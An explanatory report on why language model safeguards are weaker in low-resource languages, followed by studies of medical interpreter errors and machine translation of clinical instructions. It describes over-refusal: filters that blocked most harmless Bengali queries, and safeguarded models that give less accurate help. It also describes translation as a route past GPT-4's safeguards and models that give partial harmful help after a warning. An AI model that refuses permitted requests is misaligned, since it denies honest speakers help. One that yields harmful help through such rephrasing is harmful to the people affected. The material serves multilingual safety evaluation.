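# How idiom, register and grammar in lower-resource languages can make language models unsafe

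## How can phrasing make a language model unsafe?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud, and to answer the rest. Declining a request is called a *refusal*.

Whether a model refuses a request should depend on what the speaker wants, but it also depends on the request's language, idiom, politeness and grammar. A model may refuse a request in English but answer it fully in Yoruba. It may also refuse a harmless question, or answer one the speaker never asked, because it misread an expression that native speakers know.

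The problem is worst in languages with little digital text. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found weaker protection in these languages across the literature, starting with a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful requests was enough to get many of them past GPT-4's safeguards.

### How a model learns to refuse

During *pretraining*, a model processes a vast collection of text, most of it English, and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. It learns languages such as Swahili and Bengali only from whatever text in those languages the collection contains. After pretraining, it can continue almost any text, including harmful text, and does not reliably refuse harmful requests.

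That habit comes from *safety training*. Developers collect examples of harmful and harmless requests and write the answers they would want. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate those answers. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A variant, constitutional AI, replaces many of the human comparisons with a model's own judgements against a set of written principles. Developers also attack their own models to find harmful answers, which is called red-teaming, and train on what they find. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that most of these methods were designed for English and need large labelled datasets, which most languages lack.

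A model learns to refuse harmful requests by generalising from examples, not from a general rule that it could apply in any language. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes how models learn to use many languages in pretraining, while the later safety training covers far fewer of them. A model may therefore be able to carry out a request in Swahili even though its safety training included hardly any Swahili requests that it should refuse.

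Many developers add a *guard model*, a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. It can check the request before the main model answers, or the answer before the user sees it. This helps when the two systems make different mistakes. But guard models also learn from examples, often from the same language as the main model. PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, learned from 1.91 million examples, 77% of which were machine translations of English material, according to Mustafa and Wu.

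*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested several such systems on sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words, and others were harmless but looked hateful, for instance because they quoted an insult to object to it. The larger version of Qwen3Guard, a guard model reported to cover 119 languages, missed 9% of the hateful sentences in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. It also flagged 20% to 31% of the harmless ones, depending on the language. Its makers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, so these are not its error rates in normal use. Two of the paper's three authors are also affiliated with a company that sells competing technology. But these caveats don't easily explain the gap between English and Arabic, since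 the task was the same in both.

### Low-resource languages, idiom, register and morphology

A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text for training models, however many people speak it. Researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource, though it has about 230 million native speakers.

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), an analysis of 150 papers that use the term, found limited agreement on what qualifies as low-resource. Mustafa and Wu separate a shortage of text from a shortage of tests and from a shortage of research institutions, because a language can have one without the others. A language's status can also change. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) gives Arabic as an example of a language that used to be low-resourced and may no longer be. The definition also affects results. In *Challenges and Recommendations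 for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 multilingual studies, 19 of the studies include a low-resource language under a common classification, but the count falls to 13 if Indonesian, Thai and their peers are excluded from the category.

An *idiom* is an expression whose meaning cannot be worked out from its words. The Malay idiom *makan angin*, literally "eat wind", means to go on an outing.

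*Register* is how formal, polite or technical language is. An Indonesian would write "I don't know" to an official as *saya tidak tahu*, but might write *gue nggak tahu* to a friend in Jakarta. Only the last word is the same. Textbooks and newspapers contain plenty of the formal version, but people talking to a chatbot may well use the informal one.

*Morphology* is how words are built from meaningful parts such as stems and affixes. English mostly uses separate words, but a single Swahili word can be a whole sentence. *Nitakusaidia* means "I will help you": *ni* is "I", *ta* marks the future, *ku* is "you" and *saidia* is "help". Replacing *ni* with *si* gives *sitakusaidia*, "I will not help you". A model that mishandles that short prefix gets the opposite of what the speaker said, and the software that splits text into pieces for the model does not always split words between their meaningful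 parts.

*Grammatical mood* is the form that marks a sentence as a command, question, statement or condition, as in the command "close the window" and the condition "if you closed the window". *Code-switching* is mixing two or more languages in one conversation or sentence, as people do in everyday speech in Singapore and much of India and Africa.

### What the speaker meant and how the model took it

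Any request has an intention behind it, and the model responds as though it had one. Crossing the two gives four outcomes.

| | The model takes the request as harmful | The model takes the request as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker means harm | It refuses, as its developers intended | It answers, and a harmful request gets help |
| The speaker means no harm | It refuses a harmless request (*over-refusal*) | It answers: usefully if it understood the question, perhaps dangerously if it did not |

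The bottom right cell looks like success, and safety tests seldom examine it, but a model can correctly judge that a speaker is honest and still answer the question wrongly. Someone in Spain who writes *estoy constipado* has a cold, but a reader misled by the English word "constipated" would suggest a laxative. No safeguard would stop that answer, because nothing in the exchange looks harmful. Lemofouet and colleagues report a more serious case in Hausa, a major language of West Africa, in which an open model from OpenAI recommended toxic local products as safe for people. The cause may have been poor Hausa or poor knowledge of the products, but the danger to the person asking is the same either way.

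In the top right cell, the speaker wants something harmful and gets it. A *jailbreak* is a way of wording a request that gets a model to give help its safety training should prevent. Someone who simply asks in their first language may get past a safeguard without knowing it was there, although the word "jailbreak" suggests a deliberate trick.

Over-refusal (bottom left) denies honest speakers help they should have had. Some developers have tried to stop attacks with filters that block any text to which a model assigns a low probability, on the theory that attacks are unusual text. But a model trained mostly on English also assigns a low probability to ordinary Bengali. In one experiment described by Mustafa and Wu, such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries.

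The table simplifies by treating recognising harm and refusing as a single act, but a model can recognise harm and still give some help. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI safety institutes and other public bodies. Two open models in the test sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful help anyway, in languages including Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili.

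Harmful answers and needless refusals sometimes trade off across languages. Mustafa and Wu cite a test in which Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English and was more likely to refuse harmless requests in those languages. But *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) found many cases where speakers of a language get more of both.

Researchers took four open models and made a second copy of each with the refusal mechanism removed. Both copies then answered harmless questions that sound sensitive, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The "safety cost" of a language is how often a grader, itself a language model, found the copy without safeguards more helpful. A model that writes poor Thai does so in both copies, so comparing them separates the effect of the safeguards from the model's general skill in the language. The cost was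 generally higher outside English, and most of the other languages also got less protection from harmful answers than English did. Refusals explained only part of the cost. Often both copies answered, but the one with safeguards gave less detailed and less accurate information. If a model were merely too strict or too lenient in a language, either its safety cost or its protection from harmful answers should be worse than in English, and the other should be better. Where both are worse, the model is worse at telling harmful from harmless requests in that language, and adjusting its strictness won't fix that.

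Researchers measure the top right cell with the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. The rate depends on the test as well as the model. Mustafa and Wu give the example of ChatGPT, whose rates on three sets of Chinese test requests were 1.6%, 3.1% and 53%. The requests in the third set, FLAMES, were built around Chinese values and social norms. Someone who ran only the first two sets would have thought the model nearly safe in Chinese.

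### Why the failures stay hidden

A developer learns of a failure only if someone tests for it in the language where it occurs and can judge the answer. Most tests are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count of 144 safety datasets, of which 113 were only in English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications on language model safety and found that the research gap between English and other languages is growing.

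Tests in other languages mostly begin as English ones. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 sets of test questions and found that native speakers had written all the material in eight. Only two were pure translations, but 25 mixed translated, synthetic and native material, and translation from English was the commonest source overall. Translators, human or machine, tend to produce standard written prose, so the idioms and casual registers that might trip a model never enter the test. Eighteen of the 27 safety sets made no allowance for dialect or mixed language, and five systematically measured over-refusal. (One author did the scoring, and a second who rescored a sample agreed only moderately, so the exact counts could shift.)

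Translating a safety test can also damage it. Researchers building one Chinese and English test found that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe passages and altered others without indicating it. Another team found errors in 71% of its Bengali translations, which it then revised. *Lost in Translation?* (2026), which translated English test requests into five Indian languages, reports that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact while others become distorted or vanish. If a model responds safely to a garbled request, that does not show it would refuse a clear one.

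Few developers employ speakers of Telugu or Igbo to grade a model's answers, so most use another language model, which may be weak in the same languages. Eight of the 33 studies in the survey of machine grading mentioned above had not checked their grader against human judgement, and three of those eight were grading answers in low-resource languages. *IndicSafe* (2026), which used GPT-4o to grade more than 60,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages, did have bilingual people check 5% of them. Agreement was fair but well short of complete.

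In the government exercise, human annotators and the machine grader disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15%). The most common cause was answers that gave a warning followed by harmful help, which the grader passed because of the warning. Machine graders also err in the other direction. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes a check in which GPT-4o graded the same answers in the original language and in English translation. The two verdicts matched between 72% and 90% of the time, and for Igbo and Swahili the translated versions received more "harmful" labels.

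Labelling errors can especially distort the results of small studies. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small open model from Meta with 75 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages combined. The most striking figure, 24% for one group of Yoruba requests, comes from six answers that a guard model labelled unsafe and no Yoruba speaker has read. A gap between English and the other languages seems likely, since it appeared in all five, but its size in Yoruba is unknown until somebody reads those six answers.

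Even a well-graded test usually ends in a count of unsafe answers per language. The count doesn't show whether an idiom, a verb ending or a polite form of address caused the trouble, or how much harm a given mistake could do. Researchers who study medical interpreters have worked on that problem for decades. They compare what the patient said with what the doctor heard, name each error by type, and judge separately whether it could have affected the patient's care. Safety tests mostly ignore misunderstanding, and developers could use this method to separate the errors that hardly matter from those that could injure someone. It is of little use for studying people who deliberately seek harmful help, because the speakers in the interpreter studies are honest.

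## Which interpreter errors put patients at risk?

Medical interpreters work aloud, so researchers can record a visit and look for errors in the transcript. In 2003 the American paediatrician Glenn Flores and his colleagues published such a study of 13 visits by children from Spanish-speaking families to a hospital clinic. Professional hospital interpreters worked in six of the visits. The other seven used *ad hoc interpreters*, untrained people who happen to be available, including nurses, social workers and one patient's 11-year-old sister.

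### Five types of error

Flores's team sorted the errors into five types. An *omission* leaves out something the speaker said, such as how much of an antibiotic to give and for how many days. An *addition* puts in something nobody said. One interpreter told a mother to put hydrocortisone cream on her baby's whole body, when the doctor had meant only the rash on the face.

In *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters*, Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015) used the same types to classify interpreters' errors with adult patients in California. Their transcripts include examples of the other three. A *substitution* replaces the speaker's words with words that mean something else. For example, a clinician asked whether a patient felt better than before surgery, but the interpreter asked only whether the patient felt better now. *Editorialization*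 adds the interpreter's own opinion. After a patient said she had never seen an eye doctor, the interpreter told the clinician that this made no sense for diabetes. *False fluency* is the use of a wrong word, or one that does not exist in the language. One interpreter turned a normal blood pressure of 100 over 60 into "one hundred over six hundred and ten".

Some errors fit more than one type. A wrong number, for example, could count as a substitution or as false fluency. In a Tehran study, *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* (Labaf, Shahvaraninasab and colleagues, 2019), two Azeri-speaking doctors listened to the same 20 interviews and counted the omissions, additions and mistranslations. They agreed almost perfectly on omissions and additions but only moderately on mistranslations, which are harder to judge than missing phrases.

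Flores's team did not count departures from the literal wording as errors when they were due to idiom. That was sensible, because an interpreter has to depart from the literal words of an idiom to convey its meaning, but it means the team's totals can't show how often idioms cause trouble. In one case, an interpreter used a Puerto Rican word for mumps that a mother from Central America didn't understand. The word was correct Spanish, so a check for mistakes in the interpreter's Spanish would have missed the problem.

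### Fewer errors, or less serious ones?

The 13 visits contained 396 errors, about 30 per visit, and 52% of them were omissions. Flores's team judged that 63% of the errors had a *potential clinical consequence*, meaning that they could have altered the child's medical history, the diagnosis, the treatment, the parents' understanding or the plans for follow-up. The share was 77% for errors by ad hoc interpreters and 53% for errors by hospital interpreters.

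Flores (2006) drew on this study in *Language Barriers to Health Care in the United States* when he wrote that ad hoc interpreters are considerably more likely to make errors that could harm patients. Each error by an ad hoc interpreter was more likely to be consequential, but ad hoc interpreters made about 18 consequential errors per visit, compared with about 20 for hospital interpreters. Dividing by the shares above gives roughly 23 errors of all kinds per visit for ad hoc interpreters and 38 for hospital interpreters, whose higher total offset the smaller share that were consequential.

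One child also has a large effect on the ad hoc figures. The 11-year-old sister made 58 errors in a single visit, 49 of them (84%) potentially consequential (Flores, 2006, *Language Barrier*). Without her, the other six ad hoc visits average about 13 potentially consequential errors each. The study's 13 visits are too few to show much about which kind of interpreter exposes a family to more danger.

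In 2012 Flores and his colleagues published a larger study, of 57 visits to the two biggest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professionals interpreted in 20 visits and untrained, ad hoc interpreters in 27, while 10 had no interpreter. The researchers found 1,884 errors and judged that 18% had potential consequences. Flores's summary for Physician's Weekly gives the example of mistaking tablespoons for teaspoons, which triples a dose. The share of errors with potential consequences was 12% for professionals, 22% for ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter, so by this measure ad hoc interpreters were no better than none.

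Among the professionals, those with more training did better, but years of experience made no difference. Interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, compared with 33 for those with less. Of the better-trained group's errors, 2% had potential consequences, compared with 12% for the less trained group. The 2% is probably based on few errors, since the figure for all the professionals together was still 12%. Interpreters who complete long courses may also have been better to begin with.

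Another weakness of counting errors per visit is that an interpreter who says more has more chances to make them. Nápoles and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing 32 visits into segments of continuous speech and calculating the share of segments the interpreter got wrong. Professional interpreters got 25% wrong in person and 23% wrong by video. Ad hoc interpreters (a nurse and four adult children of patients) got 54% wrong.

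Nearly all of the gap between ad hoc and professional interpreters came from two habits. The ad hoc interpreters left more out, with omissions in 33% of segments against 16% for professionals. They also answered questions themselves instead of passing them on, in 16% of segments against 1% for professionals. The researchers treated this as a sixth type of error. For example, when a clinician asked how often a patient had chest pain, the interpreter replied that she had had it for a week. Substitutions and false fluency were rare in both groups. The relatives apparently knew enough words in both languages but lacked the discipline to relay everything each person said.

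It is less clear that the ad hoc interpreters' errors were also more serious. Two doctors rated 8% of them as moderately or highly significant, compared with 3% of errors by professional interpreters in the room and 7% by those on video, but chance could explain the differences (p = 0.14). The paper still describes the odds of a serious error as significantly lower with a professional in the room, and gives an odds ratio of −0.06. Odds ratios can't be negative, so this is presumably the logarithm of one. Its confidence interval, −1.05 to 0.92, includes zero, so the result is compatible with no difference. Even if the average error is no worse, a patient whose interpreter makes twice as many errors will probably experience a larger number of serious ones.

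This study included only five visits with ad hoc interpreters and five with a professional in the room. The researchers could not randomly assign patients to interpreters because clinic staff thought it unethical to give anyone an untrained one. But other research supports the general finding. Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues (2023), in *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, reviewed 37 studies and found five, all American, in which there were fewer consequential errors with professional interpreters than with ad hoc interpreters or no interpreter.

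### Why the studies disagree about danger

The two Flores studies and the California one found similar numbers of errors per visit, but very different shares that mattered.

| Study | Visits | Errors per visit | Share judged consequential | Consequential errors per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores's 2003 study | 13 | 30 | 63% | 19 |
| Flores's 2012 study | 57 | 33 | 18% | 6 |
| Nápoles and colleagues | 32 | 27 | 7% (moderately or highly significant) | 2 |

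Differences between the ad hoc interpreters, which Labaf and colleagues suggest as the explanation, can't be the main reason the two Flores studies differ. The share of errors that could put patients at risk fell just as steeply for professionals, from 53% to 12%, and removing the 11-year-old from the earlier study still leaves the ad hoc share above 70%. The change of setting doesn't explain much either, since one would expect errors to matter more in an emergency department than in a clinic.

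I­t is more likely that the reviewers drew the line in different places. The ratings by Nápoles and colleagues show how much this can matter. Their doctors scored each error from 1 (insignificant) through 2 (mildly significant) to 4 (highly significant). The average score was 1.67, and 7.1% of errors scored 3 or 4. Suppose that nearly all of those scored 3, and call the share that scored 2 *m*. Then:

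1 + *m* + 2 × 0.071 = 1.67, so *m* ≈ 0.53

About 53% of the errors were mildly significant, and about 60% had at least some significance, which is close to the 63% that Flores's team found in 2003. The figure falls from 60% to 7% if the mild errors are excluded. This doesn't prove that the reviewers in 2012 were stricter, but a stricter standard would explain the drop even if interpreters behaved the same way. Anyone who reports what share of a chatbot's answers are dangerous also has to decide how serious an error must be to count, and figures from teams that decide this differently are not comparable.

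### Common errors and dangerous ones

Nápoles and colleagues also broke the serious errors down by type. The last column below multiplies their counts by their percentages.

| Type of error | Number | Rated moderately or highly significant | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 565 | 6.0% | 34 |
| Answering for the patient or clinician | 115 | 8.7% | 10 |
| Substitution | 108 | 13.0% | 14 |
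| False fluency | 39 | 5.1% | 2 |
| Editorialization | 28 | 0% | 0 |
| Addition | 16 | 12.5% | 2 |

A substitution was about twice as likely as an omission to be serious, but omissions were so common that they made up more than half of the serious errors. Someone trying to prevent the most harm would therefore start with omissions, though a reviewer with time to check only a few errors should look at substitutions. The figure for additions is unreliable because it comes from two errors out of 16.

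The worst errors in the transcripts sound reasonable. A doctor said that a patient could take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter said every four. That raises the daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) from 4 grams to 6, and too much damages the liver. Another patient said, "My chest does not hurt", and explained that he couldn't breathe when he walked fast, but the interpreter reported chest pain. A listener would probably question a more absurd error, such as a blood pressure of 100 over 610. This may partly explain why false fluency did comparatively little damage, although 39 errors are too few to be sure.

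Clinicians and patients seem to have noticed very little of this. On a five-point scale for quality, clinicians gave the ad hoc interpreters an average of 3.5 and the in-person professionals 3.1. With so few visits, that is no real difference. Patients gave both groups 3.4. But the doctors who later studied the transcripts gave the ad hoc interpreters 1.6 for conveying what the clinician meant, and the professionals at least 3.0. Someone who reads a chatbot's fluent answer in their own language is in much the same position as those patients, because they have no transcript or reviewer to help them spot errors.

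Clinicians who try to speak the patient's language can also make mistakes in visits with a professional interpreter. Kwan and colleagues describe a study that counted these mistakes, known as false fluency, in visits with a hospital interpreter. In 42% of cases, the interpreter failed to correct the mistake. The rest happened while the interpreter was out of the room or on the telephone.

Relatives in the Tehran study made a different mix of errors. By one reviewer's count, 41 of their 61 errors were additions and 14 were omissions. Labaf and colleagues suspect that relatives who forgot part of what they heard filled the gap with what they already knew. Relatives who lived with the patient did add more. Fifty of the 61 errors occurred in translating the patient's Azeri into the doctor's Persian, so most of them affected what the doctor learned about the patient. The paper reports that about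 half the errors were clinically important, but its tables show 36% for one reviewer and 35% for the other.

This is also the only one of these error counts for a language other than Spanish. Azeri builds long words by adding suffixes to a stem, so the count could have shown whether word structure causes interpreters to make mistakes. But the reviewers did not record the wording of the errors, so nobody can now tell whether a suffix caused any of them.

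### Potential harm and observed harm

A 12-year-old boy, whom Flores calls Raul, came to a Boston emergency department with dizziness and a headache and had to interpret for his mother. She said that he had looked pale, *pálido*, but Raul told the doctor that he had been "like paralyzed". Any reviewer would classify that as an error of potential clinical consequence, since paralysis would point the doctor towards different illnesses. But Flores doesn't say that Raul's treatment suffered. The error counts above also cover only potential harm, and nobody followed the patients to see whether the errors hurt them.

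In *Language proficiency and adverse events in US hospitals*, Divi, Koss and colleagues (2007) collected 1,083 reports of adverse events (unintended harm or failures in care) from six hospitals. Among patients with limited English, 49.1% of the reported events involved physical harm, compared with 29.5% among English speakers. The harm was moderate or worse in 46.8% of the harmful events for patients with limited English and 24.4% for English speakers. Communication failures contributed to 52.4% of all reported events for patients with limited English and 35.9% for English speakers.

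These are shares of reported events. They do not show that patients with limited English have more accidents, because the hospitals could not say how many such patients they had treated. If staff are less likely to hear about a minor mishap from a patient they can't talk to, fewer minor events get reported, and the harmful share rises even if the care is no more dangerous. One hospital also supplied 157 of the 251 reports about patients with limited English. The reports rarely recorded whether an interpreter was present, so they don't show whether interpreting errors caused the harm.

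A comparison of individual patients gives weaker results. *Are Language Barriers Associated With Serious Medical Events in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients?* (2005) compared 97 children who had a serious medical event in one American hospital with 475 similar children who did not. Interpreters had been assigned to 14.4% of the first group and 11.2% of the second, a difference of about three children among the 97, which could easily be chance. For Spanish speakers alone, though, Flores reports that families who asked for an interpreter had more than twice the odds of a serious event. The hospital also counted outcomes that were only potentially adverse, so these events were not necessarily all injuries.

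Studies disagree on whether patients who have interpreters are readmitted less often. In one that Kwan and colleagues reviewed, 24.3% of patients who had no interpreter at admission or discharge were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 14.9% of those who had one both times. Three other studies found no link.

A 2010 report by the University of California, Berkeley and the National Health Law Program examined 1,373 malpractice claims and traced 35 cases of death, brain damage and other severe harm to inadequate interpreting. In one of them, described in Undark's *Where Interpreters Are Scarce, Immigrant Health Care Is Lost in Translation*, staff used no hospital interpreter for a nine-year-old Vietnamese girl, even when prescribing a drug that doctors don't usually recommend for children. The 35 cases are 2.5% of the claims, but that share is a poor measure of how often language barriers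 injure people, because most injured patients never sue, and those who can't speak the language of the courts may be the least likely to.

Single cases can at least show how a misunderstanding led to an injury. Flores describes a 10-month-old girl with anaemia whose parents spoke only Spanish. A nurse with broken Spanish explained that the baby had "low blood" and needed medicine. The pharmacist showed the parents how to use the dropper, and they nodded. The label, in English, called for 1.2 ml a day. The parents gave her a tablespoon, about 15 ml, or 12.5 times the dose. She vomited, spent a night in hospital and recovered. The parents never received the dose in a language they could read, though nobody mistranslated a sentence as far as the account goes. Hospitals may now try to use machine translation to provide such written instructions. Flores's remedy is to have parents repeat the dose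 back and measure it out in front of the pharmacist.

In the best-known case, from 1980, 18-year-old Willie Ramirez developed a sudden headache and arrived at a hospital in a coma. *Tool Helps Hospital Staff Improve Communications for Patients with Limited English Skills* (Clancy, 2012) reports that his family told the doctor they thought he was *intoxicado*. Among Cubans the word can mean that someone feels ill from something they ate or drank, but the doctor took it to mean a drug overdose. Ramirez was actually bleeding in his brain, and he lost the use of his arms and legs. Flores writes that doctors spent more than 36 hours on the overdose theory before they found the bleeding, and that the hospital paid a $71 million settlement.

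Accounts differ on who misunderstood. Clancy says it was the doctor. Flores says it was the paramedics, after the patient's girlfriend and her mother repeated the word to them. The National Academy of Medicine cites a version in which an untrained interpreter got it wrong. Clancy also notes that the doctor relied partly on a physical examination. The family was mistaken too, because Ramirez didn't have food poisoning, so a perfect translation would have given the doctor another wrong explanation. But it would have removed the main reason to suspect drugs and perhaps prevented much of the delay.

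In another of Flores's cases, the error was grammatical. A mother told a junior doctor that her two-year-old *se pegó* ("hit herself") when she fell off her tricycle. The girl had a broken collarbone. The doctor understood the verb but thought someone else had hit her, and reported suspected abuse. "They hit her" would have been *le pegaron*, which has the same verb with a different pronoun and ending. A social worker came without an interpreter and had the mother sign over custody of her two children, who spent 48 hours in protective care.

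## Does machine translation make the same errors?

American hospitals often give families written instructions only in English, because professional translation can take days. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a machine could do the work, using 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families going home. Professionals and a machine each translated them into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali.

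The hospital used Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural machine translation model that only translates, unlike the language models behind chatbots. It had also tried an OpenAI language model on two sets of instructions per language, but its language staff preferred Azure, and its informatics leaders feared that a language model would make things up.

The team divided the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators then scored each section without knowing whether a person or the machine had translated it. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care. One of the most serious errors turned advice to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, into advice to check a "test tube". A less serious one turned "changes in sensation" after surgery into "changes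 in poetry".

| Language | Sections with an impactful error: machine | Sections: professional | Whole documents with an impactful error: machine | Whole documents: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Families take home whole documents, so the last two columns matter more to them. In Spanish, errors in 7% of the machine's sections were enough to affect 24% of its documents. (The professionals' 12% is four documents against the machine's eight, a difference that could be chance.)

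Even the professional Chinese translations had an impactful error in 59% of documents, which suggests strict grading. Each language had its own graders, so the machine's scores in Chinese and Somali are not directly comparable. But the same person graded the human and machine versions of each text, so strictness alone can't explain the gap in Somali between 13% for human translations and 92% for machine translations. The graders may sometimes have recognised the machine translations by their clumsy style, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

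A shortage of digital text may explain the Somali result, but Chinese has plenty of text and machine translation still did much worse than professional translators. Martos and colleagues point to differences in sentence structure between Chinese and English. They also tried to improve the system by giving it documents the hospital had already translated (1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese), but only the Vietnamese output got better. The hospital most needed this option for Somali, but Microsoft did not offer it for that language.

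### Do language models translate better?

Language models now translate very well into Spanish. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 100 real instructions from a Boston emergency department. Two doctors and two interpreters rated the translations 5.0 out of 5 on average for freedom from dangerous errors. They flagged only one translation, which used *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", and then accepted the term as a regional variant.

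Results in other languages vary more. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, asked 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers to rate translations of 20 real instructions into six languages. GPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali. Its Armenian translations scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, while professional translations scored 3.6. But in Bengali, which the researchers also class as digitally underrepresented, GPT-4o scored 3.6 and the professionals 3.5. A hospital therefore can't predict translation quality from a language's low-resource status.

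When professional linguists corrected GPT-4o's Armenian translations, the score rose to 3.9, higher than for translations that professionals wrote from scratch. In most languages, correcting was also much faster than translating from scratch. In Somali, it took about 4 minutes per text instead of 21. But in Armenian it took 11 minutes instead of 13, presumably because there was so much to correct.

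Machine translation of Haitian Creole may have improved. Medical Xpress (2024) reported on a study in which the rate of potentially significant errors in Haitian Creole was 33.3% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3% for professional translators. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. The models translated 22 patient leaflets into eight languages and then back into English, and software scored how closely the result matched the original's meaning, from 0 to 1. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Tagalog 0.950, nearly the same as Spanish at 0.954. The researchers class Haitian Creole and Tagalog as low-resource because each makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

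This is weaker evidence than the Seattle study, because no speaker of Haitian Creole or Tagalog graded the translations. Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that the scoring software may miss a wrong dose, or "take" turned into "do not take". Professional translations scored 0.92 to 0.94, below the averages for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, so a high score may reflect literal translation more than good translation. The leaflets were also tidy public documents that the models may have seen in training, whereas doctors write real discharge instructions in a hurry.

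Results also look very different depending on how much text counts as one item. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got at least 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. According to *Beyond translation* (2026), a review that describes the study, the figures for Russian were about 89% and 80%, and up to 6% of instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors. The Chinese result seems to contradict the Seattle study, where 52% of Chinese sections had an impactful error. But suppose that 10% of sentences are wrong, that the errors fall at random, and that a section has five sentences. The chance that a section contains at least one error is then:

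1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

So much of the disagreement could come from counting sentences in one study and whole sections in the other.

### Speech

Translating speech is harder, because people hesitate, repeat themselves and leave sentences unfinished. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) used 14 passages of doctors' speech from real visits, including the "ums". The app and trained interpreters each translated the passages into six languages, and professional translators translated the results back into English. A clinician judged 33.3% of the app's translations clinically wrong, compared with 4.8% of the interpreters'. The app's error rate was 14.3% for Spanish and Vietnamese together and 42.9% for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili together.

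The size of the gap is uncertain because a single clinician decided what was clinically wrong, and some errors may have arisen in the translation back into English. The choice of interpreter also mattered. Three of the interpreters' four clinical errors were in Amharic, where the app did only slightly worse, with four. The paper also lists eight clinically wrong passages in Burmese but only four linguistically wrong ones, although the clinician reviewed only passages with a language error. These counts are consistent only if the count of linguistically wrong passages leaves out partial errors.

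Language models may handle conversation better than older translation software. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), interpreters rated translations of talk from 20 visits to a hospital in Taiwan. GPT-4o's median accuracy score was 5 out of 5, and Google Translate's was 2. However, one of the researchers reviewed the translations before choosing which 40 of the 2,450 exchanges would be rated, so the true gap may be smaller. None of the studies here included a comparable test in a low-resource language.

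### Interpreter errors in machine output

None of these studies sorted machine errors into Flores's five types. The matches below are an interpretation of the researchers' published examples, so they show that a type of error can occur but not how often.

In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on four sets of instructions in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. In instructions for a pregnant woman with bleeding, ChatGPT-4 left "fetal" out of the Albanian for "fetal heart rate", so a reader could mistake the result for her own heart rate. Interpreters may leave things out because they forget part of a long explanation, but that can't explain this omission, since the software had the whole text.

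ChatGPT-4 also added an explanation of a medical acronym in Portuguese. This addition is an error under a strict count, but it probably helped, because the translator who reviewed it noted that Brazilians don't use acronyms for medical conditions. Google Translate stayed closer to the original by replacing the English acronym with a Portuguese one, but this was less useful because patients wouldn't recognise it.

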